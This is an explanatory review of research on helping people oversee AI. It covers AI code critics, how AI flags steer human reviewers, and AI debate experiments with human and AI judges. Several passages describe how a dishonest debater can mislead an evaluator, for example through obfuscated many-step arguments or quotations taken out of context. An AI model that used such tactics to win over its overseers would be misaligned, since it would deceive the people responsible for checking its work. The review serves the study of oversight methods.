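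People did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments. Some also lacked knowledge of the programming libraries involved, and some bugs were hard to find. The researchers point out that better human reviewers surely exist, but these contractors came from the pool whose judgments OpenAI used to train ChatGPT.

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had made itself. An earlier evaluator had already caught all of ChatGPT's bugs, so they were easier for people to find than the planted ones.

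The critics also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. People who worked from CriticGPT's comments wrote reviews that were about as complete as CriticGPT's alone and contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints, though still more than unaided people's reviews. No setting of the critic alone balanced completeness and false claims as well as these teams of a person and CriticGPT did. However, contractors preferred the team's review to an unaided person's 60% of the time, no better than the 63% for CriticGPT alone. The teams did better only on false claims, and the study does not show how much that matters. The researchers did not know which balance would produce the best training data.

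They also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first evaluator had rated flawless, most of which were not about code. When it reported a problem, people reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second evaluator gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of supposedly flawless answers. The difference suggests that critiques help people find flaws, but the two sets of answers were not alike, because the first included only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Seeing a critique may also have made people easier to persuade that something was wrong.

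### What newer critics can find

Those critics came from the GPT-3 and GPT-4 eras, and AI systems have since become much better at finding bugs. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) took bugs that people had confirmed and fixed, traced them to the code changes that introduced them, and had AI agents review those changes. In public projects, the best agent, running Claude Opus 5, named the known bug in its first five comments 71.9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from five months earlier, did so 47.7% of the time. The best agent also found 64.2% of the bugs that had got past the original review and were discovered only after developers accepted the change.

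These tests involved no human evaluators. They also measured only whether the known bug appeared in the list, so the other four comments could be true, trivial or false. The agents scored up to 25.5% lower on private code from one large company. Finding the bugs there more often required knowledge of the rest of the project, which an evaluator would probably also need to check the comments.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, measured the quality of the criticisms themselves by recruiting 45 scientists to assess 2,960 of them, made about 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and the rest from three AI agents. The scientists worked in the papers' fields and spent 469 hours on the task. They judged whether each criticism was correct and, if it was, whether it was significant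 and then whether it came with enough evidence.

Of the criticisms from the agent running GPT-5.2, 60.0% met this combined standard, compared with 48.2% of those from each paper's best-rated human reviewer. All three AI agents made more incorrect criticisms than that reviewer, but the agents' correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported. One agent warned that a chemistry program could fail when two of its inputs were too similar, and quoted the manuscript, the relevant lines of the program and the software library's manual. This critique is useful because an expert can check each quotation.

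The comparison may have favored the agents, because they could make at most five criticisms per paper and leave out their weaker points, while human reviews averaged 8.8. The scientists also assessed criticisms one by one, so the study does not show whether editors make better decisions when they read AI reviews. That would be hard to test, because there is no agreed standard for a correct editorial decision. When a large AI conference twice had separate committees judge the same papers, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

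About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews. But criticisms from different AI reviewers overlapped 21% of the time, compared with only 3% for different human reviewers, so several AI reviewers add less than the same number of people would. The AI reviewers also made recurring mistakes, such as not knowing a subfield's methods, losing track of material spread across several files, and exaggerating small problems. An evaluator who knows these patterns could at least look out for them.

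### How flags steer attention

A critique directs the evaluator's attention to one part of the work and may draw it away from the rest. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez et al., 2024) tested this with 29 developers, nearly all professionals. The researchers planted 48 issues in twelve small programs, from misleading documentation to logic errors. The developers reviewed some programs from scratch and others starting from a review by ChatGPT (then running on GPT-4). For a third set, they started from a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers had written this review but presented it as AI-generated, to imitate a future AI critic that misses nothing important.

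| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review provided (average) | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the developer's final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues in the final review (typical) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on, across 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time per review (average) | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
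| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers who started from ChatGPT's review reported more issues than those working alone, but no more of the planted ones. ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42% of the planted issues on average, and the developers added few of the rest. For example, ChatGPT missed a serious error in a number converter, which used base 8 where hexadecimal requires base 16. Developers kept an average of 7.1 of ChatGPT's 8.8 issues and added about 4.7 of their own, compared with the 7.7 they found when working alone. Some drop is natural, since ChatGPT had already listed issues that they would have found. But they also tended to comment on the same lines as ChatGPT, while developers working alone spread their comments more widely.

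The extra issues were mostly less serious than the planted ones. Two other developers rated severity from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, other issues developers had found unaided averaged 1.8, and other issues from ChatGPT averaged 1.6. The two raters agreed only moderately, so small differences in these averages mean little.

The study was too small to rule out a real benefit or a real harm. The estimated effect of ChatGPT's review on the odds of finding a planted issue was almost exactly zero, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about half the odds to about double. The differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant either. The complete review had a large effect because developers kept nearly everything in it, so a better critic would probably have led them to report more of the important problems. But the complete review contained no false issues,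 so its effect doesn't show that developers can tell good comments from bad ones.

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing people the AI review only after they have finished their own. This keeps their search independent but saves no time, and developers may not like it. Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, had ten people at a Swedish software company try two assistants. One showed its review at the start, while the other only answered questions. The researchers chose the second design partly to prevent the steering that Tufano and colleagues had found. Most participants preferred to see the AI review first, especially for large or unfamiliar changes, which are the ones they are least able to check. The researchers did not measure accuracy.

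AI reviews did not clearly save effort in everyday work either. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) found that code changes at a company took longer to complete after the company introduced AI reviews, and that people left roughly as many comments as before. Developers may have spent the extra time fixing problems that the AI had found, in which case the delay was worthwhile.

### The advert-review study

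A much newer study found a larger effect. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company checks AI-generated video adverts for products. An AI model compares each scene with the product's catalogue photos and reports differences, such as an extra pocket on a pair of trousers or a garbled label. Human reviewers accept or reject each finding and add anything the model missed. On 60 adverts, reviewers who saw the AI findings marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes, compared with 26% for reviewers who did not see them.

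These percentages come from different groups of reviewers, and the verdicts were combined differently. The 58% uses the majority verdict for adverts with several reviewers and the single verdict for adverts with one, while the 26% is the average of two people who worked later. One had never seen the adverts and marked 33% of scenes. The other marked 19%, down from 57% when reviewing the same adverts with the AI findings two weeks earlier. Comparing that reviewer's two rounds removes differences between people, but the round without findings came second, when the reviewer may have been tired or bored. Over the 60 adverts in that round, the reviewer's typical time per advert fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5, and the share of scenes marked fell from 25% to 12%. The newcomer also sped up but kept marking about the same share of scenes.

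The software also pushed people towards the findings, because reviewers had to respond to every finding before submitting a review, and accepting one automatically filled in the corresponding answer. Differences in time do not seem to explain the gap. Even when people reviewing without findings took at least 4.1 minutes, the typical time with findings, they marked only 35% of scenes, compared with 65% in the majority verdicts on the same adverts. Because the gap is this large and a similar change appeared within one person's reviews, the findings very probably did make people mark more scenes, though the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

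It is less clear whether the extra marks were correct. Reviewers accepted 75% of the AI's findings about the product. In a separate test on 120 scenes that people had labelled without seeing the AI's output, only 46% of the scenes the AI flagged were defective. The difference may be because reviewers accepted many false findings, or because the adverts in the main study had more defects than the test scenes.

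A rough calculation suggests that whether reviewers accepted too many of the AI's findings depends on how many scenes in the main study were defective. In the separate test, 24% of scenes were defective, and the AI flagged 90% of the defective scenes and 33% of the sound ones. In the main study, it flagged 70% of all scenes. If it was equally accurate there, about 65% of the scenes were defective and 84% of its flags were right. Reviewers, who accepted 75% of findings, were then if anything too sceptical, and people working without findings missed most of the defects. But if 24% of scenes were still defective and the AI raised more false alarms, only about 31% of its flags were right and reviewers accepted far too many. Agarwaal and colleagues think the main study probably did have more defective scenes, but they have no independent labels for it and say they cannot measure over-trust.

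The evidence that findings steered attention is clearer. In scenes that more than one reviewer saw, 26 of the 29 problems the AI had not flagged were marked by only one reviewer, compared with 30 of the 260 it had flagged. Reviewers with findings also agreed fairly well about the product, scoring 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. The two people who worked without findings scored only 0.17. A company that used agreement between reviewers as a sign of quality would see a large improvement even if everyone had accepted the same false findings.

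The software asked reviewers about every part of the advert, even when the AI had found nothing wrong with it. This was important for the narration script, because in 60 of the 88 reviews that reported a script problem, the AI had raised no script issue. Reviewers could not have reported those problems if the software had asked only about the parts the AI had flagged.

### From more flaws to better verdicts

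People use critiques to reach verdicts, and an evaluator who finds more flaws may not reach better ones. In a simple model, an evaluator sees a correct program and an incorrect one, each with a critique, and has to pick the correct one. The evaluator rejects a program if its critique is convincing, and guesses if both critiques are convincing or neither is. Let $p_1$ be the probability that the critique of the incorrect program convinces the evaluator, and $p_0$ the probability that the critique of the correct one does. Then

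$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_1 - p_0).$$

If $p_1$ is 80% and $p_0$ is 60%, the evaluator is right 60% of the time. A more aggressive critic might raise these to 95% and 85%. The evaluator would recognise more of the real flaws, but accuracy would fall to 55% because it depends on the difference between the two rates, as with hits and false alarms. The critic in the summarisation study was prone to this problem because the researchers made it write critiques even of summaries with no flaws.

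Saunders and colleagues first tested whether critiques helped evaluators compare answers, treating the combined judgment of five unassisted people as correct. Critiques written by people made evaluators significantly more accurate. Critiques written by the model produced a small improvement that could have been due to chance, and the researchers dropped the test because it needed too much data. The standard they used may also have hidden some of the benefit. If a critique revealed a flaw that all five people had missed, an evaluator who acted on it would have been marked wrong.

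McAleese and colleagues ran a stricter test on difficult competition problems, where a full set of automatic tests could establish which programs worked. They gave contractors one working program and one faulty one, with an AI critique of each, and 20 minutes to pick the working one without running the code. The critiques did not significantly improve their choices. The experiment used an early critic without the search over 28 candidates, so it is weak evidence of what a current model could do.

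The same researchers did not test whether critiques lead to better-trained models, which was the purpose of the project. They assumed that catching more bugs would produce better training data, but noted that this could fail because a critic may correct some human biases and introduce new ones. If the critic pushes all evaluators in the same direction, the trained model will learn that bias. Random mistakes by individual evaluators do less harm because they partly cancel out.

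The researchers' explanation for the failure on competition problems also applies to other critics. ChatGPT rarely solved these problems, so the researchers had to generate many programs to find pairs that people could not easily tell apart. The critic had one attempt at each program and generally could not spot the bugs either. More attempts or a stronger critic might have found them. But a critic with about the same abilities as the model that wrote the work may often miss the errors that evaluators most need help with.

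## Debates in which the AIs can read what the evaluator cannot

An evaluator who can't tell whether a critique is correct could ask for a critique of the critique, but the second critique may be wrong too. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed making this exchange a contest between two AIs. Each AI answers a question, the two take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true, useful information. Only one AI can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

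In one example, two AIs, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the evaluator's mind. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because she has given up on Alaska. The evaluator therefore follows a single line of argument and never sees all the merits of each place.

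A short debate can settle a question that the evaluator could never work through alone. Suppose Alice is asked how many prime numbers there are up to a million. The true count is 78,498, but she says 78,500. She must then give a count for each half of the range, and because the two counts have to add up to 78,500, at least one of them is wrong. Her opponent, Bob, points to a wrong half, Alice splits it again, and after about twenty rounds a single number is left. The evaluator only has to check that Alice's counts add up at each step and whether the last number is prime.

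Irving and colleagues generalised this with a result from complexity theory. Let $H$ be a judge who can make only quick checks, meaning checks whose running time grows as a polynomial in the length of the question $q$. Alice wins a debate with perfect play if

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1,$$

that is, if she has an opening statement $x_0$ such that, whatever Bob replies, she has an answer, and so on until the judge agrees with her. A judge who checks one unchallenged answer can handle the class NP, which contains problems whose solutions are quick to verify. With debate, the same judge can handle PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomical amount of time.

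With human judges, the proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a whole story consistent, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. The researchers tried this with a photograph that two debaters could see and the evaluator could not. Each debater could reveal one pixel. An honest debater might say that a certain spot is a cat's green eye. An opponent who claims the animal is a dog could say the green is a blade of grass, but would then have to explain why there is no green just above or below it. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie once everyone knew how to play, but they ran no formal experiment.

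If the claim is true, an AI that trains by debating copies of itself should learn that honesty wins. Several conditions have to hold:

- The debaters must be about equally capable, or the stronger one could tell lies that the weaker one can't refute.
- The evidence they reveal must be impossible to fake. Nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the evaluator never sees the coin.
- The evaluator must be able to follow each step, and must accept a sound refutation even of something they already believe.
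- The evaluator must also mark a debater down for one refuted point, even if that debater's other points were more moving.
- Opinions must settle by the end. If every new statement swings the evaluator to the other side, the winner is whoever speaks last.

### Arguments too tangled to refute

The complexity result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the false half by counting the primes himself. A real debater may know that a conclusion is false without knowing where the argument for it goes wrong. Michael and colleagues recount that Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran into this problem, known as obfuscated arguments, when they had people debate counterintuitive physics questions. A dishonest debater could make a long argument from many small steps, and neither side could say with confidence which step contained the mistake.

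Suppose such an argument has a hundred steps and one of them is false. If the honest debater has to guess which step to challenge, the evaluator will find the challenged step sound 99 times out of 100. An evaluator who reacts by distrusting all long arguments will reject the correct ones too.

Later protocols try to reduce the computation an honest debater needs. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debates in which the side with the correct answer has the higher expected score whatever strategy its opponent uses, even if its own computing power is limited. This works only for questions that the honest side could work out itself in a manageable number of steps.

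Another protocol, prover–estimator debate, is designed for tangled arguments. One debater breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each one is to be true, without having to name the false one. If each of the hundred steps looks 99% likely and the doubts are independent, there is only a 37% chance that all of them are true, which is enough reason to doubt the conclusion. A correct argument with the same structure would be doubted for the same reason, so the method suits conclusions that remain likely even when individual steps are slightly uncertain. Both replies are theoretical, and the experiments with human evaluators described below used simpler formats.

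### Hiding the story

Irving and colleagues wanted to supervise AIs that think better than the evaluator. Such systems hardly existed in 2018, so they suggested testing debate with debaters who know more than the evaluator. Most of the later experiments used QuALITY, a set of hard reading-comprehension questions, many about old science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words. Researchers pair the correct answer with the wrong answer that earlier readers found most tempting. The debaters can read the story, but in the standard version of the test the evaluator sees only the question, the two answers, the arguments and whatever the debaters quote. General knowledge helps little with invented events, and in 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates the evaluators started out 45% to 55% confident in each answer.

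The quotations have to be genuine, because otherwise a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different plot and the evaluator would have no way to find out. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues used a program that searched the story for the exact words of each quotation, ignoring punctuation and capitals, and marked the quotation as verified or unverified. They told evaluators to trust only the verified ones. But the program confirms only that the words are in the story. A debater can still quote a line out of context or leave out the one that matters, and the opponent has to expose this.

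### One debate, turn by turn

Michael and colleagues published a debate between two people about *The Cool War*, a story in which a Soviet spy called Pashkov sells small arms to two Cubans. Debater A had the correct answer, that Pashkov wanted scapegoats for his own plans. Debater B argued that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans.

A and B wrote their opening statements without seeing each other's. A quoted a report that two Cuban agents were under arrest, that a cache of small arms had been found, and that the Cubans blamed "a fat little Russian" for framing them. B quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans before the sale, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The evaluator's confidence in B rose from 50% to 70%, partly because the evaluator mistakenly thought A's evidence didn't mention arms. The evaluator then asked A whether the fat Russian was Pashkov and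 why an ambulance kept coming up, and asked B for the whole scene of the sale.

In the second round, A pointed to the words "small arms", explained that Pashkov used the ambulance to swap places with an American colonel, and quoted Pashkov describing himself as "short and fat". B called the ambulance irrelevant and quoted some friendly talk from the end of the sale, but still did not provide the full scene expected of it. The evaluator admitted the misreading, moved to 60% for A, and asked exactly how Pashkov had framed the Cubans.

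A then showed that the sale came before the arrests, and quoted a line in which Pashkov leaves an invoice he has taken from the Cubans on the seat of a stolen car. B finally quoted the start of the sale, which it had skipped earlier. That passage supported A, because in it Pashkov slips the invoice into his pocket. The evaluator finished at 99% for A, noting that B had not contested any of A's later evidence.

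Another session on the same question was an eleven-speech consultancy, in which one person argued for B's answer with no opponent. The evaluator asked what a dishonest debater would quote in favour of the other answer. The consultant mentioned the arrests, said it would be hard to make a case from them, and left out the invoice in the stolen car. The evaluator had seen the line about Pashkov pocketing the invoice, but nobody had explained why it mattered. The evaluator ended the session 60% sure of the wrong answer and suspecting that the consultant was hiding evidence. Michael and colleagues picked these two sessions for the contrast, so the sessions illustrate how debate can help but don't indicate how often it does.

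### The experiments from 2022 to 2024

The earliest of these experiments found no benefit from the arguments. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to argue for correct and incorrect answers. Each argument came with one to three short extracts that the writer had highlighted in the story. The researchers then recruited 194 online workers as evaluators and, unlike in the later studies, let them look at the story for 90 seconds. On the roughly half of questions with the most tempting wrong answers, evaluators who had only the story were right 68.0% of the time. Those who also had the extracts were right 73.3% of the time, and adding the arguments did not improve on that (71.7%).

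Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues suspected that the arguments had failed because neither writer had answered the other. For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), they hired writers to add a rebuttal to each argument. They tried out 32 evaluators, kept the better half, and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. Evaluators answered 74.8% of questions correctly with the story and the extracts, and 72.2% when they also had the arguments and rebuttals, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups declined to answer 7–8% of the questions. Those who read the arguments were more often confidently wrong, though this tendency disappeared when the researchers gave evaluators a stronger incentive to abstain when unsure.

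In 2023, Michael and colleagues stopped showing evaluators the story. Nineteen people, including twelve undergraduates from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and evaluators. The evaluator could question both sides and decided when to stop. Evaluators were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies ($p = 0.04$). Debates averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for consultancies, and revealed only 3.5% of the story. When evaluators were at least 95% confident after a debate, they were right only 88% of the time.

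The same study found no advantage for debate when GPT-4 argued in place of people. Evaluators were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 supplied less than half as much new evidence per round as people did, and 35% of the material it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. On *The Cool War*, both AI debaters kept returning to the same line about disturbance close to the United States.

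Khan and colleagues got better arguments from the next version, GPT-4 Turbo. The model wrote 16 candidates for each argument, and a second copy, which couldn't see the story, picked the most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds. Debaters could use up to 150 words per argument and consultants 300, so that evaluators had about the same amount to read. The researchers trained 30 evaluators and kept 21, choosing them by how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions. Across 953 judgments on 47 questions, these evaluators were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. People who saw only the question and the answers were right 60% of the time, though on a separate set of 24 questions. AI judges did worse than people, at 76% with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% with no help.

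| Study | Who argued | What the comparison group had | Accuracy of comparison group | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Hired writers | 90 seconds with the story, and extracts | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Hired writers | Up to 5 minutes with the story, and extracts | 74.8% | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues | Mostly student debaters | Consultancy | 74% | 84% |
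| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Consultancy | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Consultancy | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Question and answers only | 60% | 88% |

These results are dated in one respect, because today's models can argue far better than GPT-4 Turbo. Whether that would help evaluators depends on whether skill benefits the honest side more. Khan and colleagues found that it did, at least with AI judges. When they selected harder for persuasive arguments, debaters improved more at defending correct answers than incorrect ones, and judges became more accurate. More persuasive consultants, however, made the judges less accurate. With human judges, the researchers' only check was a comparison with weaker debaters, which led to lower accuracy, though on different questions.

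Debaters have some room to improve. In 67% of the debates that evaluators got wrong in Khan and colleagues' study, the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor evidence, often missing a line that would have settled the question. A better debater would find more of those lines when arguing for the correct answer, but when arguing for the wrong one it might also find tricks that neither the students nor GPT-4 Turbo thought of. The models' training also encouraged honesty, and Khan and colleagues caution that debate may not work with a model that sets out to deceive.

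### Why the results changed

The later studies differed from the earlier ones in many ways at once. Michael and colleagues suggested that allowing rebuttals, leaving the length open-ended, letting the evaluator ask questions and hiding the story from the evaluator could all have helped. Researchers have since tested some of these explanations and found little support for most of those.

The two-turn study added rebuttal and found no gain, so rebuttal alone is not enough. More rounds don't seem to help either. When Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds with AI judges, accuracy was highest after one or two. Michael and colleagues argued that debaters lie less if the evaluator can always ask for another round, but evaluators in Khan and colleagues' fixed-length debates still reached 88% accuracy. Khan and colleagues' human evaluators were also equally accurate whether they questioned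 the debaters or read a finished transcript. This surprised the researchers, because questions should let people steer a debate towards whatever they are unsure about.

The evaluators' skill probably matters. Michael and colleagues' two best evaluators were right in all 36 debates they judged between them, and stronger AI judges did better than weaker ones in Khan and colleagues' tests. But the two-turn study also kept only its better evaluators, so selection can't be the whole explanation. The debaters' skill may have contributed too, although the difference between evaluators' accuracy when students debated (84%) and when GPT-4 did (78%) was not statistically significant.

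In both of Parrish and colleagues' 2022 studies, the evaluators and the comparison group had genuine quotations. In the later experiments, the comparison group had either nothing to read or one side's selection. This seems to me the most important change, and it affected what was measured as much as the method. The 2022 studies measured what arguments add to evidence, while the later ones measured what arguments and evidence add together. No study with human evaluators has varied access to the story while keeping everything else the same.

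### How much of the gain is access to quotations

Khan and colleagues came closest to separating the effects of evidence and argument, using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The judge was most accurate when it saw only quotations from the debaters and least accurate when it saw only their arguments, because debaters with the wrong answer could then lie more easily. Adding arguments to the quotations made it less accurate, but the researchers kept them, mainly because they are more natural for people to read. In a survey, 13 of 16 human evaluators also said they relied mostly on quotations.

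Much of the 28-point gain over no help may come from evaluators seeing the right parts of the story. Nobody has measured how much, because no human evaluators in the hidden-story experiments saw the quotations without the arguments. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) likewise points out that debate's advantage weakens when judges can see the passage, which suggests that some of that advantage comes from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking.

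Retrieving evidence is still useful. An evaluator with a thousand-page log has the same problem as one who can't read the story, and two opponents searching for quotations will tend to find evidence that a single advocate leaves out. In 74% of the consultancies that Khan and colleagues' evaluators got wrong, the evaluators had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. The explanations can matter too, as they did with Pashkov's invoice.

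Debate's ten-point lead over consultancy is harder to interpret, because the consultant was wrong half the time by design. In Michael and colleagues' study, human consultants with the wrong answer deceived evaluators 40% of the time. Overall accuracy was 74%, so assuming an even split, evaluators must have been right about 88% of the time when the consultant had the right answer. At those rates, evaluators would have been right about 85% of the time with a consultant who was right 90% of the time, which is as good as with debate.

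None of these human experiments included open consultancy, which is the fairer comparison when the AI is usually right. Elasky and colleagues compared it with debate, using AI judges to assess code and logic puzzles. Debate did better for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. A single critique provided nearly all of the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable.

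The experimenters also guaranteed that one of the two debaters had the correct answer. In real use, both answers could be wrong, and the evaluator would then choose between two false accounts, each with genuine quotations.

Hiding a story from the evaluator also imitates a lack of information better than a lack of skill. Khan and colleagues tried debates without hidden information, in which the weaker Claude 2 judged arguments by GPT-4, and found no improvement. They suspected that Claude 2 was too poor at weighing arguments, a limitation that people may not share. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on people without hiding a text, using scientific topics about which many of them started with a false belief.

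## Debates on questions where the evaluator has a prior belief

People who judge an AI's claims about vaccines or masks usually have opinions on the subject before they read any argument. The hidden-story experiments leave this out, since hardly anyone has views about the motives of an invented spy. Two later studies asked people what they believed, had them follow a debate or a consultancy, and then asked again. Their accuracy changes according to

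$$\text{accuracy after} = \text{accuracy before} + c - s,$$

where $c$ is the share of evaluators who switch from the wrong answer to the right one and $s$ is the share who switch the other way. If both are 20%, accuracy stays the same, just as it would if nobody had changed their mind. But equal switching would mean that false arguments had persuaded as many people as true ones, which is bad news for a method that relies on the truth having an advantage.

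### Claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, screened 650 people and chose 34 with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. These evaluators judged whether claims about the disease were true. The claims came from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. In each session, evaluators gave a verdict and a confidence rating before and after three rounds with two debaters or one consultant, during which they could ask questions. GPT-4o played both roles, and the researchers gave it relevant sources to cite, so evaluators still depended on the AI for some of the evidence. As in the earlier experiments, the consultant argued for an assigned answer that was wrong about half the time.

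Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 sessions. Over another 448 sessions, consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. The published figures also allow a breakdown by the direction in which people switched:

| Evaluators and method | Accuracy before → after | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 64.2% → 71.1% | 15.5% | 8.6% |
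| Mainstream, consultancy | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.4% | 22.9% |
| Sceptical, debate | 62.0% → 69.0% | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Sceptical, consultancy | 59.3% → 64.3% | 19.9% | 14.9% |

Evaluators gave up a correct answer in fewer debates (43) than consultancies (85), but switched from a wrong answer to the right one in similar numbers of each (74 and 79). In a debate, one debater always defended the correct answer. When a consultant argued against an evaluator's correct answer, the evaluator abandoned it about half the time.

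The study's abstract reports that debate improved accuracy by 15.2% for mainstream evaluators and 4.7% for sceptics, but these figures are the gaps in final accuracy between debate and consultancy. Debate itself improved both groups' accuracy by about 7 points. The gap is wider for mainstream evaluators because they did so badly with consultants, who talked them out of a correct answer 60% of the time, compared with 39% for sceptics. That difference between the groups is uncertain, because a statistical model that allowed for differences between individuals showed no clear difference in how much debate helped them ($p = 0.13$).

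The sceptics were also hardly less accurate than the others to begin with. A person can believe that masks work and still be wrong about whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. So the study provides little evidence about whether debate can correct a false belief that matters to someone. The evaluators' initial confidence is better evidence. Among those who started with a wrong answer, 62% of those with less than 40% confidence switched to the right one after a debate, compared with 33% of those with more than 70% confidence.

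People's confidence was closer to their actual accuracy after a debate than after a consultancy, with Brier scores of 0.231 and 0.335 respectively (lower is better). An evaluator who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25, so confidence after a debate was only slightly more informative than a constant 50%, and confidence after a consultancy was less informative.

The comparison with consultancy has the same weakness as in the hidden-story experiments, because the study did not include an adviser that could choose its own side. Evaluators were right after about 84% of sessions with a correct consultant and 37% of sessions with an incorrect one. If those rates stayed the same, a single adviser would match debate's 70.1% once it was right about 70% of the time. People might trust such an adviser more, which would make them right more often when it was correct and less often when it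 was wrong. Still, 70% accuracy on published medical findings is not hard for a current model to reach.

### Unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues chose subjects on which people have some opinion but little knowledge, such as quantum computers, nuclear fusion and lab-grown embryo models. Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. The researchers used these answers to recruit roughly equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs. Participants then chose between two specific statements, in this example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable.

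Next, they read a debate on the specific question between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each, and chose again. The debater with the false statement had to argue from the false general belief. In the published example, one debater points out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976 and that American regulators had banned civil supersonic flight in 1973. The other replies, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." No program checked the debaters' facts, and participants had agreed not to look anything up, so they had to decide which account of history was more believable.

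Of the 92 people in the main debate condition, 41.3% were right before the debate and 57.6% afterwards ($p = 0.028$). Among the 80 people in the consultancy condition, accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%. People changed their answers in the same pattern as in the COVID-19 study. About 20% moved from wrong to right under either method, but 22.5% moved from right to wrong with a consultant, compared with only 4.3% after a debate.

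The debates evidently gave people some reason to prefer the truth. In the debate group, 19 of the 54 people who began with the wrong answer changed it, compared with 4 of the 38 who began with the right one. People who guessed again at random would also become more accurate on average if they started below 50%, but they would abandon right and wrong answers at the same rate.

The debate group's final accuracy, 57.6%, is much less impressive than its gain. With 92 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 68%, so the group may have done no better than chance. The consultancy group happened to start ten points higher, and the two groups' final scores are too close to distinguish with samples this small.

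Two other groups in the experiment read debates in the same way, then gave verdicts before going on to discuss them. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group of 127 people and from 50.5% to 54.3% in another of 105, though neither change was statistically significant alone. Across all three groups (324 people), accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of 10 points with a 95% interval of about 5 to 16. This estimate is smaller than the headline 16 points but more dependable, and it is not far from the 7 points in the COVID-19 study.

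A debater rewarded for winning would therefore do better, on average, by arguing for the truth, but not with every audience. In the same three groups, 143 people started with a false general belief. Debate raised their accuracy from 28% to 44%, but the false side still won most of their debates. Developers who trained debaters on the verdicts of people like these would reward arguing for the false side more often than arguing for the truth.

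Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit "transfers across related subtopics". They had 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer another on the same topic, such as whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question before the debate and 58.4% (interval 49% to 67%) on the second question after it. The corrected $p$-value for doing better than chance was 1.0. The researchers argue that this group finished about as accurate as the main debate group, but the interval for that difference runs from 13 points worse to 15 points better. These results are compatible with full transfer and with none. Even full transfer would require fairly little reasoning here, because anyone who has learned that Concorde carried passengers can work out the answer about the crash.

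The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no specialists checked them. They count as true the general statement that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs, which may be true or false depending on what counts as an organ. But they scored people on the specific statements, and most of the published examples describe plain events or records.

### Voting and discussion
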